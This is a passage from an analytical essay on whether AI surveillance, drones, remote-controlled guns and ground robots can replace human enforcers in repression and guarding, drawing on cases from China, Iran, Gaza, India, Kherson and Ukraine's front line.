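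If the seventh warning brings a fine, his estimate goes back up to one in six, and it takes another nine empty warnings for that effect to wear off. The numbers are invented, and people don't learn this neatly. Some research that Ariel and colleagues review suggests that risk deters only above a threshold, in which case many people might stop obeying at about the same time. But the model shows why a state needs to punish only occasionally, which it can do by post for traffic offences.

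Even without fines, some riders would keep wearing helmets, because they had only forgotten and the robot reminded them. SUPCON says it aims to replace punishment after the fact with a timely reminder. Reminders could work for helmets, but it is hard to see them working on people who deliberately defy an order, and these are the people a ruler worries about most.

A state can also deter people by exaggerating how much it can see. Anastasopoulos and Lian compare AI surveillance to the panopticon, the prison designed by the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, in which inmates behave because a guard might be watching. When governments and technology companies portray AI as all-seeing, people censor themselves well beyond what the state can monitor. Robots could help with this bluff. McClurg cites work by Talmor and Agmon in which a team of patrol robots used deception to make a place look better guarded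 than it was. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that the bluff can collapse once people see the system fail, and that the more a state has boasted of knowing everything, the more it loses when that happens.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence that surveillance can deter political opposition. It combines records of protests and other unrest across China with local police contracts for facial-recognition software. Police bought more of the software after unrest in their area, mostly in the following quarter, and also bought more high-resolution cameras to supply it with images.

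Showing that the software then reduced unrest is harder, because police buy it where they expect trouble. A simple comparison might make it look as though facial recognition causes protests. Beraja and colleagues got round this by using the weather, which affects how likely unrest is but doesn't depend on what the police have bought. They found that weather that favours unrest led to less of it in prefectures (areas the size of a large city and its surroundings) where police had accumulated more of the software. AI bought by other parts of the government made no such difference, which suggests the effect wasn't just due to local governments being richer or more modern.

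They don't claim that China's political stability rests mainly on AI. Two mechanisms could explain the result. Cameras may have deterred people, who stayed at home because they expected to be identified. Or police may have used the software to find organisers and detain them early, which requires officers in person.

The study also found that agencies that bought more facial recognition later hired fewer police staff and shifted towards higher-skilled desk jobs that complement the software. This is some of the most direct evidence that surveillance technology can reduce the number of people a state recruits to control its population. But the agencies may not have employed fewer people overall, and part of the change could come from budgets, since money spent on software can't also pay recruits. The shift towards desk work suggests that the software replaced some of the watching, but desk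 staff can't physically detain anyone. If the officers who make arrests stayed, the ruler would still depend on them, as well as on a new group of analysts who know how the system works.

### False alarms

Surveillance software makes mistakes, and these matter most when it looks for something rare. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this part of "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". When a ruler raises the threshold for labeling people as risky, the system flags fewer innocent people but misses more real opponents.

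If a fraction *p* of people are real targets, and the system flags a share *s* of them and wrongly flags a share *f* of everyone else, then the share of flagged people who are real targets is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*). The table applies this formula to a million people and a system that is right 99% of the time about both groups.

| Real targets | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
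|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 99,000 | 9,000 | 92% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 10 | about 10,000 | 0.1% |

The first row roughly matches a traffic robot looking for riders without helmets, if one rider in ten has none. The last two rows are the cases that Anastasopoulos and Lian use for dissidents. With one real opponent in 10,000 people, 99 out of 100 alerts are false. If each alert took an hour to check, about five officers would need a year to check them all, and they would find 99 real opponents. Searching a whole country would take far more officers, so a system meant to reduce the need for enforcers could use up a lot of their time.

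The 99% figure is only an illustration, and a regime can do better by searching for people it already suspects. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI can reliably confirm who someone is when the state already has a suspect. Looking for a few hundred known faces at a railway station is much easier than predicting which of a million strangers will become a dissident. They argue that better software won't solve the prediction problem, because opponents are rare, people change their behaviour once they learn what the system looks for, and local officials distort the data to please their superiors.

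The usual safeguard, having a human check each alert, often fails. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six surveillance and policing systems, including British vans that scan faces in the street, Russia's Sfera and China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform. They found that the people using such systems often complied so poorly with oversight rules that human checks meant little. Their evidence is incomplete because they relied on public documents about partly secret systems.

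How serious an error is depends on what follows it. SUPCON says its robots recognise violations with more than 95% accuracy. If that means up to 5% of warnings are wrong, as many as 8,500 of the 170,000 warnings went to people who had done nothing wrong, and most of them probably weren't much bothered. An arrest on the same evidence would be much more serious.

False alarms can also weaken deterrence. Schelling argued that a threat works only if people expect that obeying will spare them. People have less reason to obey if the police may detain them anyway. During the pandemic, China gave people health codes on their phones that turned red when the system judged them an infection risk. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the system quarantined people without a clear explanation or a workable appeal. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned the codes of bank depositors red to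 keep them from travelling to a protest about their lost savings. By November, protests against the pandemic rules had spread to several cities, and the government dropped most of the rules in December.

After the protests that began in 2022, Iran's government installed AI-driven street cameras to detect women who broke the law on covering their hair. Anastasopoulos and Lian say that women kept defying the law. The cameras may still have deterred some women, since nobody knows how many more would have defied it without them. But in January 2026, millions of people protested across all 31 provinces. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

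## Dispersing crowds and driving people out of an area

When people gather despite the cameras and patrols, enforcers usually try to make them leave. Dispersal needs human hands less than any of the other functions, because the people in the crowd move themselves. Officers clearing a square do not have to take anyone to a particular place, and it rarely matters which street each person leaves by.

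Dispersal is the least demanding way to force people to move themselves. A man who obeys an order to walk into custody has to go towards the people he fears and stay with them, whereas a man who runs from tear gas is doing what he already wants to do out of fear. He doesn't need to trust whoever fired it, because he can see that the air is clear two streets away.

Dispersing a crowd is easier than driving residents out of the place where they live. Most people in a crowd have homes to go to, and they only have to stay away for an evening. Residents have to find somewhere else to live and stay away for months or years.

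### Which means have come from machines

The mildest method is a spoken order to leave, which can also tell people which way to go. A drone can carry a loudspeaker as well as a police van can, and Hangzhou's traffic robots already give spoken warnings. But people who have come out to defy the government may well ignore a warning alone.

Drone delivery is best documented for tear gas. On 30 March 2018, Israel's Border Police used drones to drop it on Palestinians marching near the Gaza fence, at the start of the Great March of Return protests. CTech's *Israel Used Drones to Drop Tear Gas on Gaza Protesters* (2018) put the number of demonstrators at about 30,000 and reported that a spokesman had confirmed the use of drones, describing it as one of the first operational uses of the technology. The investigative group Bellingcat concluded in *First ISIS, then Iraq, now Israel* (2018) that Israel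 appears to have been the first country to use gas from drones at protests on such a scale.

The police used the gas to keep protesters out of some places as well as to break up crowds, according to an Israeli police spokesman quoted by the trade news site DroneDJ. The site reported that the canisters injured some people. Middle East Eye's *Drones over Gaza* (2018) reported injuries, panic and death from gas grenades that drones dropped in Gaza and the West Bank that May.

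Israeli police first used the weapon against Israeli citizens in January 2022, when thousands of people in the Negev desert protested against the dispossession of Bedouin communities, according to the International Network of Civil Liberties Organizations & Physicians for Human Rights' *The Gaza Strip and Israel*. That April and May they used it on worshippers at the al-Aqsa mosque in Jerusalem, in response to riots in the compound. Photographs showed women, children and elderly people fleeing as the capsules fell.

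On 13 February 2024, police in the Indian state of Haryana fired tear gas, some of it from drones, at farmers marching towards Delhi to demand a law guaranteeing minimum crop prices. The farmers used tractors to drag away concrete blocks at the Shambhu crossing from Punjab (Telangana Today, *Police lob teargas shells as farmers break Haryana barricades, pelt stones*, 2024). At least 110 farmers suffered injuries there and at a second crossing, according to Nagpal and Rahar's *Day of drama as farmers meet resistance at Haryana border* (2024). That count covers everything the police used that day, so it gives no injury rate for the drones.

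Police still mostly use sound and water against crowds from the ground. Israeli police in the Negev used stun grenades, which startle people with a bang and a flash, and some forces own loudspeakers powerful enough to cause pain. Indian police used water cannon against the farmers. A litre of water weighs a kilogram, so a small drone could carry only enough for a brief squirt. But the crew of a water cannon truck already sits behind a windscreen, and a remote operator could in principle aim the nozzle.

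Gunfire is by far the deadliest method in these cases. At the Gaza fence, Israeli forces killed about 200 Palestinian protesters with live ammunition and injured thousands, according to the two rights organisations. *An Endless Tragedy*, by the Syrian Accountability Project at Syracuse University, counts at least 189 deaths and over 19,000 injuries from all the violence there between March and December 2018. Armies also have remotely operated guns on fixed mounts, but they use them mainly to block movement and guard places.

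| Case | What came from drones | What people on the ground did | Recorded harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaza fence, 2018 | Tear gas | Fired live ammunition and tear gas | 189 or more deaths, over 19,000 injuries, from all means |
| Negev, 2022 | Tear gas | Fired sponge rounds, used stun grenades | No total reported |
| Haryana border, 13 February 2024 | Some of the tear gas | Built barricades, fired gas, used water cannon and batons | At least 110 farmers injured, from all means |

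Gas dropped from above into the middle of a crowd gives people a reason to run but, unlike a line of officers advancing from one side, doesn't show them which way to go. The rights organisations warn that it may cause chaos where police want an orderly exit. People can then crush one another, especially in a walled compound with a few gates.

### Kherson

The clearest evidence on whether remote force can empty a place comes from Kherson, a southern Ukrainian city that Russia captured in March 2022 and lost that November. Russian troops withdrew across the Dnipro river, a few kilometres away. Since mid-2024, Russian operators on the far bank have used small drones to attack civilians on the Ukrainian-held side, where Russia has no soldiers to search houses or march anyone out.

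The Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, set up by the UN Human Rights Council, investigated the drone attacks. For *They are hunting us*, published in May 2025, its investigators interviewed 91 people and matched 124 videos to exact locations. Footage from the drones' cameras shows operators following people who were visibly civilian and dropping explosives on them. They hit pedestrians, cyclists, minibuses and ambulances. A second report by the commission, published in October 2025, covered a longer stretch of the river and reached a firmer legal conclusion.

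| | May 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of riverbank | Over 100 km | Over 300 km |
| Civilians killed | 146, June 2024 to 10 March 2025 | Over 200 since July 2024 |
| Civilians injured | 1,405 | Over 2,000 |
| Origin of casualty figures | Ukrainian prosecutors | Local authorities |
| Murder as a crime against humanity | Committed | Committed |
| Forcible transfer as a crime against humanity | "May have" been committed | Committed |

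In both reports, the Commission also found war crimes, including intentional attacks on civilians, and concluded that the main purpose was to spread terror. No court has tested these findings. Russia did not answer the Commission's questions. The Commission also looked into Russian allegations of Ukrainian drone attacks on civilians, but could not reach a conclusion because it had no access to the occupied side.

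In the Commission's reading, an army can forcibly transfer people without physically moving them, as it found had happened to these residents. It reasoned that the attacks created a "coercive environment" that left people no choice but to flee, and that the use of the same methods by many units under one command over a long period pointed to a policy. Russian channels on the messaging service Telegram also told residents to leave.

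According to city officials quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Hunted From Above* (2025), the population of Antonivka, a suburb beside the river, fell from 4,570 in May 2024 to 2,300 in December. About 570 people left in the first months, and 1,700 of the remaining 4,000 left in November and December. By then most shops had closed or moved, and buses no longer ran into much of the suburb. A Telegram post had warned in early October, "Get out of the city before the leaves fall," and the trees were now losing the leaves that residents had used for cover.

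Anastasia Pavlenko, a 23-year-old mother of two, was cycling to an appointment when a drone followed her for nearly 300 metres and dropped a munition beside her. She told Human Rights Watch that she would still live in Kherson if not for the drones. Other residents stayed until a drone destroyed their house. The Commission heard from people who had chosen to stay despite the danger and left only after they had lost everything.

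Artillery also caused part of the destruction, the Commission notes. Russia dropped 152 glide bombs on the Kherson area in 2025 and about 120 more by early September 2026, according to city officials cited in *Розбита ТЕЦ і дронове сафарі. Як Херсон готується до тяжкої зими* (2026), a report from the city by the Ukrainian news site LB.ua. The city has shrunk from nearly 300,000 people before the invasion to about 65,000, the head of its military administration says in Interfax-Ukraine's *About 65,000 people remain in Kherson*. That fall includes everyone who fled the occupation and the shelling before the drone campaign began, so Antonivka better shows what drones can do.

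The campaign has since grown. In August 2024, the regional governor counted about 3,300 drone attacks over thirty days, which killed seven people and injured 112, or roughly one casualty for every 28 attacks. By October 2026, he was claiming up to 6,500 strikes a week (Mukhina, 2026, *Russia used everything but nuclear weapons against civilians in Ukraine’s Kherson Oblast*). That is a large increase, even though it compares a peak week with an average one. The Commission's chair said in September that civilian casualties from drones near the front had risen again (Pitsuriak and Kovalenko, 2026, *UN*).

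Tens of thousands of people still live in Kherson. Remote force emptied some riverside areas almost completely, but this took months, killed hundreds of people and destroyed nearly everything residents needed to live there. It also gave Russia no control over the ground. Russia claims to have annexed the whole province, but Ukraine still controls the depopulated bank, and a Russian administration there would need people to run it.

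Russian officials used other methods to expel particular people. In 2022 and 2023, in the occupied part of neighbouring Zaporizhzhia province, they accused residents of acting against Russia and took them to a checkpoint at Vasylivka, where officers read out an order and told them to walk 10 to 15 kilometres across the fighting zone to the Ukrainian side. The residents were forced to move themselves, but according to the Commission, they had first been arrested, detained, searched and sometimes tortured, all of which require enforcers with physical access to the person.

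### Crowds that come back and people who cannot leave

A dispersed crowd can return the next day. Several thousand people were back at the Gaza fence on 25 May 2018, eleven days after the protests there peaked (al-Mughrabi, *Dozens of Palestinians injured by Israeli gunfire, tear gas in Gaza border*, 2018), and the protests went on for months. Indian farmers were still trying to pass Shambhu in December 2024, ten months after police first used tear gas on them. According to Newsreel Asia's *Farmers' Protest* (2024), tear gas and rubber bullets put at least 15 of them in hospital in one day, and a farmer promised that more farmers would come the next day.

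To stop a crowd from re-forming, enforcers have to hold the ground, detain the organisers or frighten people into staying home. Only the last can be done entirely from a distance.

Some people stay even when force is used to make them leave. Gas will not drive away someone who sits down and accepts it, and someone who has chained himself to a gate cannot leave even if he changes his mind. If one person in 50 from a crowd of 30,000 stayed, 600 would remain. A ruler could wait for them to give up, keep hurting them, kill them or send people to carry them away.

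Others have nowhere to go. Those who stayed in the worst-hit places near the Dnipro were mainly old people, people with limited mobility or no money, and those caring for relatives or property. Kherson residents told LB.ua they feared that looters would take their flats or that they would have nothing to come back to. In early June 2026, drones set fire to a block of flats in the most dangerous part of the city. The residents had stocked 20 fire extinguishers, but more than 70 flats burned out and six elderly people died in them.

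The threats in Kherson also broke Schelling's rule that obeying a threat must spare the victim. The Telegram posts told people to leave but also told them that "any movement is a target", and the drones attacked the cars and buses people might have left in.

On the opposite bank, the same kind of danger has trapped people in Oleshky, a town under Russian occupation. Its population has fallen from about 24,000 before the invasion to about 2,000 now, according to Ukrainian government estimates in Human Rights Watch's *Ukraine* (2026). People who escaped described drones constantly overhead, mines on the roads and no organised way out. Human Rights Watch found credible signs that Ukrainian forces may have used drones and mines there, but did not determine who was responsible for particular attacks.

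### Bystanders, weather and countermeasures

Remote force also hits people outside the crowd. In Gaza, a UN inquiry found that a drone had dropped tear gas on a field hospital with clear medical markings, and a foreign correspondent saw a drone tear-gas a tent of women and children about 500 metres from the border, according to the two rights organisations. Guns fired by people did more harm. By May 2018, the Committee to Protect Journalists had documented at least 14 journalists hit by live rounds at the Gaza protests (CPJ 2018).

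Wind carries gas away from its target, sometimes back towards the police. Cloud hampers drone cameras, so people in Kherson waited for overcast days to go out. But by autumn 2025, witnesses were telling the Commission that drones also flew in bad weather and at night.

Protesters and residents have found defences against drones. At Shambhu, a 17-year-old from Amritsar flew kites to bring down the drones that were dropping gas and smeared toothpaste around his eyes against the fumes, according to the People's Archive of Rural India's *I feel imprisoned at Shambhu border*. Kherson has hung nets over 50 kilometres of streets, and police units shoot drones down, according to Kushnir's *'This Is My Home'* (2026). Operators have responded by flying some drones on a thin optical cable, which makes jamming useless against them, and LB.ua reports that these have reached a district that small attack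 drones had never reached before. A crowd with kites can't keep up with an army that adapts this way, though a police force with a few drones might adapt more slowly.

### What people still did in the crackdowns

In each protest case, machines added to a force of people without replacing it. At the Haryana border, concrete walls and nails on the road did much to hold back the farmers, with police and paramilitary forces behind the barriers. On the second day, when farmers tried to cross the barricades at Khanauri, police charged them with batons and fired gas, according to The Tribune's *Haryana hits back after Punjab objects to use of drones*. DW's *India* (2024) mentions reports that police detained some protesters. The Wire reported that during a third attempt to march, Haryana watched the farmers with drones while barricades, tear gas and paramilitaries held them back, and the organisers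 called the march off.

In its January 2026 crackdown, Iran's regime relied even more heavily on people, including foreign militias. A regime brings in foreigners when it has too few people willing to shoot, or doubts the ones it has. Machines that could clear streets without such people would have been very valuable to it.

People still fly the drones in Kherson. The Commission identified individual operators, their units and their commanders, up to the general in charge of the whole river front. Each of them could refuse, but they work from a distance, safe from the people they attack, and don't have to face a crowd that might win them over.

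### Whether remote repression calms or inflames

Heather Roff, a scholar of autonomous weapons, argues in a post on the academic blog Duck of Minerva that these weapons would give authoritarian rulers a cheap and reliable way to stay in power. She starts from a theory of political survival in which a leader lasts as long as he keeps enough powerful supporters satisfied. These supporters include the people who carry out his violence, and automating it would free him from their demands for pay and status. She considers the objection that people eventually rise up against constant terror, and replies that this depends on the ruler's money, foreign aid and technology.

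A reader commenting below the post argues from less advanced riot-control robots, which would still need human operators, but fewer of them. The operators could work from a few buildings where their superiors could record what they did, and a small number of armed loyalists could keep many unarmed operators in line. An operator in no danger has less reason to shoot, so the state could rely more on less-lethal force and avoid giving the opposition "powerful symbols", such as a dead student.

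Fear is plausibly one reason officers shoot, and drones don't make officers safe while they still have to hold the barricades. On the first day at the Haryana border, protesters throwing stones injured 24 police, according to officials cited by ETV Bharat (2024). In Gaza, Israeli forces had gas drones and still killed about 200 people with live rounds. The drones may have prevented other deaths, but they did not replace rifles.

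Others expect remote weapons to increase the use of force. The Policing Project, a group at New York University's law school, has proposed a moratorium on American police using robots to injure or physically threaten anyone. It acknowledges the argument that distance could let officers use irritants where they would now use guns, but it worries that police would use force more often because people find it easier to hurt a figure on a screen than a person in front of them. Kherson is an extreme example of this. The operators were in little danger and could see exactly whom they were attacking, and their videos circulated with music, edited like a video game. But they were attacking an enemy population in a war, and police might be more restrained with their own neighbours, or with people they expect to meet again.

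The strongest reply to Roff is that indiscriminate force can bring out people who had meant to stay at home. Suppose a person has a chance *a* of being hurt if he marches and a chance *b* if he stays at home. If *h* is how bad the injury would be and *g* is what marching is worth to him, he stays at home only if (*a* − *b*) × *h* > *g*. With invented figures of 10% for *a* and 1% for *b*, marching adds nine percentage points of risk. If gas and bullets also hit clinics and homes, so that *b* rises to 6%, marching adds only four, and the deterrent is less than half as strong even though the streets are as dangerous as before. Anger at the attacks may also raise *g*.

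More accurate remote weapons could keep *b* low by hitting only the people they were meant for, but this helps a ruler only if his operators are told to spare people who obey, and do so. Drone-dropped tear gas isn't accurate enough for that. The Kherson drones are accurate enough, but their operators used them to hunt civilians one at a time.

The protests in Gaza and at Shambhu can't settle the question. Both continued for months after police first used gas from drones, but the protesters also faced soldiers or barricades and had grievances that gas could not resolve. A fair test would compare similar protests that police tried to disperse with and without machines.

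Another problem with the hope of avoiding martyrs is that the machines film what they do. Human Rights Watch and the Commission matched footage from the Kherson drones to streets and victims, and used it as evidence that the operators knew they were attacking civilians. The videos became public because channels close to the drone units posted them to frighten people. A more careful ruler would keep his recordings secret, but people in the crowd could still film with their phones.

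## Blocking movement and guarding places

After a crowd goes home, enforcers often try to close the area so that it can't come back. This is much the same task as guarding a warehouse, because both mean keeping people out. Schelling counted exclusion among the few things that force can achieve without any effort from the victim. A wall can keep people out without hurting them, whether or not they are afraid. But people climb walls, cut through fences and dig under both, and most barriers have to let some people through.

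### From the alarm to the repair

Keeping a line closed takes five steps, and machines or plain concrete can do a good part of each except the last.

| Step | What does most of the work | What still needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting an approach | Cameras, radar, fence sensors | Judging what an alarm means |
| Deciding who may pass | Passes, lists, face recognition, or a rule that nobody may | Cases the rule doesn't cover |
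| Warning | Signs, sirens, loudspeakers | Explaining to someone who doesn't understand |
| Stopping | Walls, ditches and locked gates, with guns behind them | Stopping someone who must not be hurt |
| Repairing the barrier | Crews with tools | Nearly all of it |

Walls and locked gates stop most people without anyone having to threaten them. Guns mainly discourage people from climbing or cutting these barriers.

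Deciding who may pass is easy to automate when everyone's papers are in order, because a turnstile can read a card or a face. The Israeli army already uses face recognition and biometric records on Palestinians living under occupation, for instance when they apply for travel permits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Israel deploys remote-controlled robotic guns in West Bank* (2022).

Exceptions make a gate hard to run without people on site. A remote operator could decide over a video link whether to admit a woman in labour whose permit ran out yesterday, but someone has to be there to open a lorry whose load doesn't match its papers, or to lift an old man who collapses in the turnstile. A ruler can avoid some exceptions by turning away everyone whose papers are wrong, whatever the reason, so the number of people he needs at a gate depends partly on how much harm he will accept.

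### Remote guns at Gaza and in the West Bank

Israel installed remote-controlled machine guns along its fence around Gaza. Rafael, a state-owned arms company, developed the system, known as Sentry Tech or See-Shoot. The National's *Israel paves the way for killing by remote control* reported in 2010 that the guns sat on watchtowers every few hundred metres. They fire 7.62 mm rounds, a common infantry calibre, according to Aviation Week's *Israel Defends Gaza Border With Remote-Control Guns*.

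The operators were all women soldiers, mostly aged 19 or 20, who aimed and fired with a joystick from a distant room. According to *Automated border*, an early description in Ynet, they could fire as soon as they had identified a terrorist, but The National reported that an officer had to authorise the shot. The army would not say how many people the guns had killed. Israeli media put the number at several dozen by 2010, and the army acknowledged killing at least two Palestinians with them the previous December, several hundred metres inside the fence.

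Michigan Public's *The View Of Gaza, On 24/7 Video* (2016) describes one of the control rooms, at Nahal Oz, an army base beside the boundary. Each soldier watched three screens with five views apiece and could switch between colour, black-and-white and heat images. When someone in Gaza came too close to the fence, she marked the spot with a red diamond, which set off a siren and put the location on a shared map. The information then went to commanders or to soldiers in the field, so the guns worked alongside patrols. None of this equipment could see underground. In 2014, eight Hamas fighters climbed out of a tunnel a few yards from a spot where the army later kept a camera and a machine gun.

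In 2022 the Israeli army installed gun turrets in the West Bank, with a pair on a guard tower above the Al Arub refugee camp and others in the city of Hebron. They fire less-lethal munitions, namely tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets. Soldiers inside a tower choose the target and the munition, and software then tracks the target and adjusts for wind and distance before the gun fires. Michal Mor, who runs the manufacturer, Smart Shooter, says that a human always decides who is a legitimate target and that soldiers can lock the gun onto a particular part of a person's body.

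The army told the Los Angeles Times that the turrets reduce inaccurate fire and keep soldiers out of danger. Residents said that the turrets fired without warning and had repeatedly covered the whole hillside in gas, so people kept their windows shut. Accurate aim doesn't protect residents when the operator chooses to fire gas. The lack of warning matters too, because people can obey a threat only if they know what they are supposed to do. A 19-year-old student described almost nightly clashes in which soldiers stormed the camp while the gun fired gas up and down the hill. The turrets covered the soldiers, but the army still had to send them into the camp.

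South Korea has also used remote-controlled guns along its border with North Korea. Very few civilians may enter the demilitarised zone there, so the guns' operators seldom see a farmer.

### Nahal Oz on 7 October 2023

The Gaza boundary system failed when Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. About 5,600 people stormed across the boundary, killed some 1,200 and took 251 hostages, according to The Times of Israel's *Fall of border post enabled Hamas invasion of Be’eri on Oct. 7*. *15 minutes that sealed Nahal Oz's fate* (Shoval, 2025) describes what the Israeli army's own inquiry found at the base with the control room.

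| Time | What happened at Nahal Oz |
|---|---|
| 6:29 | Rockets begin to fall, and observers report people approaching the fence |
| 6:33 | An observer sees the first explosion at the main fence |
| 6:37 | Another explosion hits the second fence, the last barrier before the base |
| 6:45 | About 65 attackers have reached the base |
| 7:05 | Attackers get inside |
| 7:09 | Observers start to leave their posts, with attackers at the command post's entrance |
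| 7:43 | The first attack drone arrives, cannot contact anyone on the ground for guidance and fires at the football pitch |
| About 10:20 | Attackers take seven observers captive from their shelter |

The observers detected the approach at once and kept reporting, and two minutes after the first rockets an officer was announcing infiltrations over the radio. The observers had also reported unusual movements near the fence in the weeks before, but their commanders did not read these as preparations for an attack, according to Israel National News.

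The barrier and the guns failed to stop the attack. Four minutes passed between the explosions at the first and second fences. Near Kibbutz Nirim, a bulldozer went through the fence at 6:30, according to Ynet's *Shrinking Gaza buffer zone let terror through, shows IDF probe*. Israel had once barred Palestinians from a kilometre-wide strip inside Gaza, but ceasefire agreements had reduced it to 100 metres, which left defenders less time to react.

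The role of the remote guns is less clear. Shoval does not mention them firing. At the Paga post, further south, army investigators found that Hamas had struck surveillance systems first and disabled equipment that could have given the defenders a significant advantage, according to Ynet's *IDF probe*. An operator can't aim without her camera, so the guns may have been useless before most of the attackers arrived.

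Even with working cameras, the operators might have had too many targets. The attackers took about six minutes to get from the second fence to the base. If an operator needed 30 seconds (a guess) to choose a target, get permission and fire, each operator could have fired at no more than 12 of the 65 attackers in that time. Remote guns protect the people who fire them, but they don't speed up decisions when a person has to approve each target.

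The control room also needed its own guards. It was 850 metres from the fence, and its designers had protected it against rockets but not against people on foot. Of the 162 soldiers on the base, 81 were combatants. The watchtowers around the base were empty, and the machine guns meant for them were locked in storage, according to Ynet's *Lone guard, breached fence, abandoned posts*. Thirty-one women took refuge in one shelter with six weapons between them. The attackers killed 53 soldiers at the base and abducted ten.

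Remote operation was only partly to blame. Soldiers and tank crews on the spot were overwhelmed too, and the inquiry mostly blamed a lack of basic preparation for a ground attack. But remote guarding had made it possible to leave the line thinly manned, and having the control room so close to the fence gave Hamas a single place to attack.

The army plans a more advanced version of the See-Shoot guns and has moved some control rooms further from the boundary, according to Israel National News' *3 years after 10/7*. It also plans to arm the observers and train them in shooting and hand-to-hand fighting.

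### Ground robots at the front in Ukraine

Ukraine has begun to put guns on ground robots, which can move, unlike guns on fixed towers. In the best-known case, a Ukrainian unit claims that a single robot held a position for 45 days without infantry. The robot was a Droid TW 12.7, a remotely operated tracked vehicle with a heavy machine gun. Its manufacturer, DevDroid, prices it at $26,000 to $29,000, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat robot equipped with Browning 12.7 mm heavy machine gun*.

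An army spokesperson quoted in Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026) said the robot defended a "key intersection under constant adversary attack" and disrupted every attempted breakthrough. Drones found Russian soldiers and passed on their location, and an operator about 10 kilometres away fired the gun. Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko, in *‘Robots don’t bleed’*, report that, according to the corps, the robot needed only light maintenance and a battery recharge every two days.

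The unit's commander, Mykola Zinkevych, described the robot's maintenance in Business Insider's *A Ukrainian unit told us how its lone gun-toting robot fought*. Every two days the robot left its post so that a crew sheltering about four kilometres from the front could service and reload the gun and recharge the battery. This took about four hours, and later two, after the soldiers bought spare batteries with their own money. At four hours each, about 22 absences over 45 days would have been some 88 hours, or 8% of the time, not counting the journeys.

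Zinkevych also said that the robot went to several positions, wherever a local command post asked for it, which is hard to reconcile with 45 days at one intersection. UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Ground Drone With Machine Gun Defends Frontline Position Solo* reports that the unit deployed the robot daily to a contested sector, which suggests that it made regular visits. The accounts also disagree on the date. The army spokesperson placed the operation in summer 2025 and Business Insider in December, though Euromaidan Press had already reported it in November. All the accounts depend on the unit, its parent corps or the manufacturer, and none gives an independent count of the Russian attacks the robot faced. A remotely operated gun, with drones to find its targets, probably kept Russian soldiers from crossing some open ground for several weeks.

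Robert Tollast, a land warfare expert at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, told Kottasová and colleagues that ground robots would probably struggle to hold territory, and compared them to tanks without infantry support. A machine gun covering a road junction can't search a nearby cellar for soldiers who crept in overnight.

Deccan Herald's *Killer robots* reports that most ground robots last about 24 hours before their batteries die or the enemy finds and destroys them. After uncrewed machines clear a trench, according to the same article, soldiers must go in to hold it or at least to change the batteries. 404 Media's *Ukraine says Russians are surrendering to robots* reports that after one robot assault, the Ukrainian brigade sent people in to secure the position, where they found Russian bodies.

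Very few people may be enough to hold a front. *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that in some sectors at most 12 fighters hold five to ten kilometres, with support from drones, ground robots, sensors, minefields and artillery. According to the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive*, Brigadier General Andriy Biletskyi, who commands the corps that made the 45-day claim, argues that ground robots could cut the need for frontline infantry by up to 30% by the end of 2026 and eventually by up to 80%.

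In Ukraine's largest reported robot assault, the Russians were the side guarding the ground. In early November 2026, Russian military bloggers published footage of what they said were 28 Ukrainian ground robots attacking near Lyman. Defence24's *28 robots for an assault?* (2026) cites a Russian channel as saying that 18 of the robots carried two grenade launchers each, two carried automatic grenade launchers and eight carried explosives. The channel claimed that Russian troops spotted the robots and stopped them with drones. The Ukrainian command had not confirmed the attack by 6 November, and the number of robots, the outcome and any part played by infantry remain uncertain. 24h's *Ukraine tung 28 robot lao vào phòng tuyến Nga* reports that the video shows drones hitting one robot after another, and that there is no clear evidence that any robot reached the Russian positions.

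If the Russian account is right, remote force alone stopped that attack. Flying drones have an advantage over the guns on the Gaza towers, since operators can send many of them to the place under attack. Ukraine's defence ministry makes a similar claim for its own drones, reporting that they had destroyed or disabled 4,073 Russian ground robots in 2026 by 23 November (Fraza, *Українські військові уразили понад 4000 російських наземних роботів*, 2026). These were machines, however, which nobody minds destroying. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, thinks Ukraine's defeat in that attack matters little, since the country is producing tens of thousands of ground robots and a later wave could succeed.

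### The manual work behind a guarded line

Each of these systems needs people to look after it, but accounts of remote guarding tend to leave these people out. The robot in the 45-day claim had no soldier beside it, but a crew had to reload its gun and charge or change its batteries 22 times. A Ukrainian spokesperson told Washington Technology that there is never enough battery charge or ammunition.

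Fixed equipment also breaks down. On the eve of the Hamas attack, only three of the five surveillance balloons around Gaza were working, according to Israel National News. At Kibbutz Nahal Oz, the village near the base, power cuts had disabled the security cameras that morning, and the kibbutz had no funding of its own for a generator or repairs, Ynet reports.

Machines can take over some of this work. The Israeli army says the Jaguar, an armed robot that patrols the Gaza boundary, drives itself to a set destination and recharges itself (The Defense Post, *Israel Deploys Semi-Autonomous Machine Gun Robot to Gaza Border*). Ukraine's defence ministry counted 31,398 ground robot missions in October 2026, most of them supply runs (The Kyiv Independent, *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*, 2026). A robot can carry ammunition to a gun, but someone usually has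 to load the robot and then the gun.

Remote guns are easier to maintain in peacetime. A gun on a tower can run on mains power, and it needs little ammunition if it seldom fires. Its mechanics can work in daylight without being shot at, and they never have to lay hands on a protester, but they could still stop work. A ruler who replaced his sentries with remote guns would need fewer people on the line, but each remaining mechanic or electrician could put a longer stretch of it out of action. The worst moment for him would be just after a breach, when someone has to go out and close the gap while the people who made it may still be there.

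### Telling people apart

How well remote guarding works depends heavily on who is approaching. Against an army, the main problems are the enemy's numbers, firepower and attacks on the machines. Soldiers may generally shoot enemy soldiers on sight unless those soldiers are surrendering, so a guard who sees a man with a rifle coming from the enemy's trenches needs to know little else before firing.

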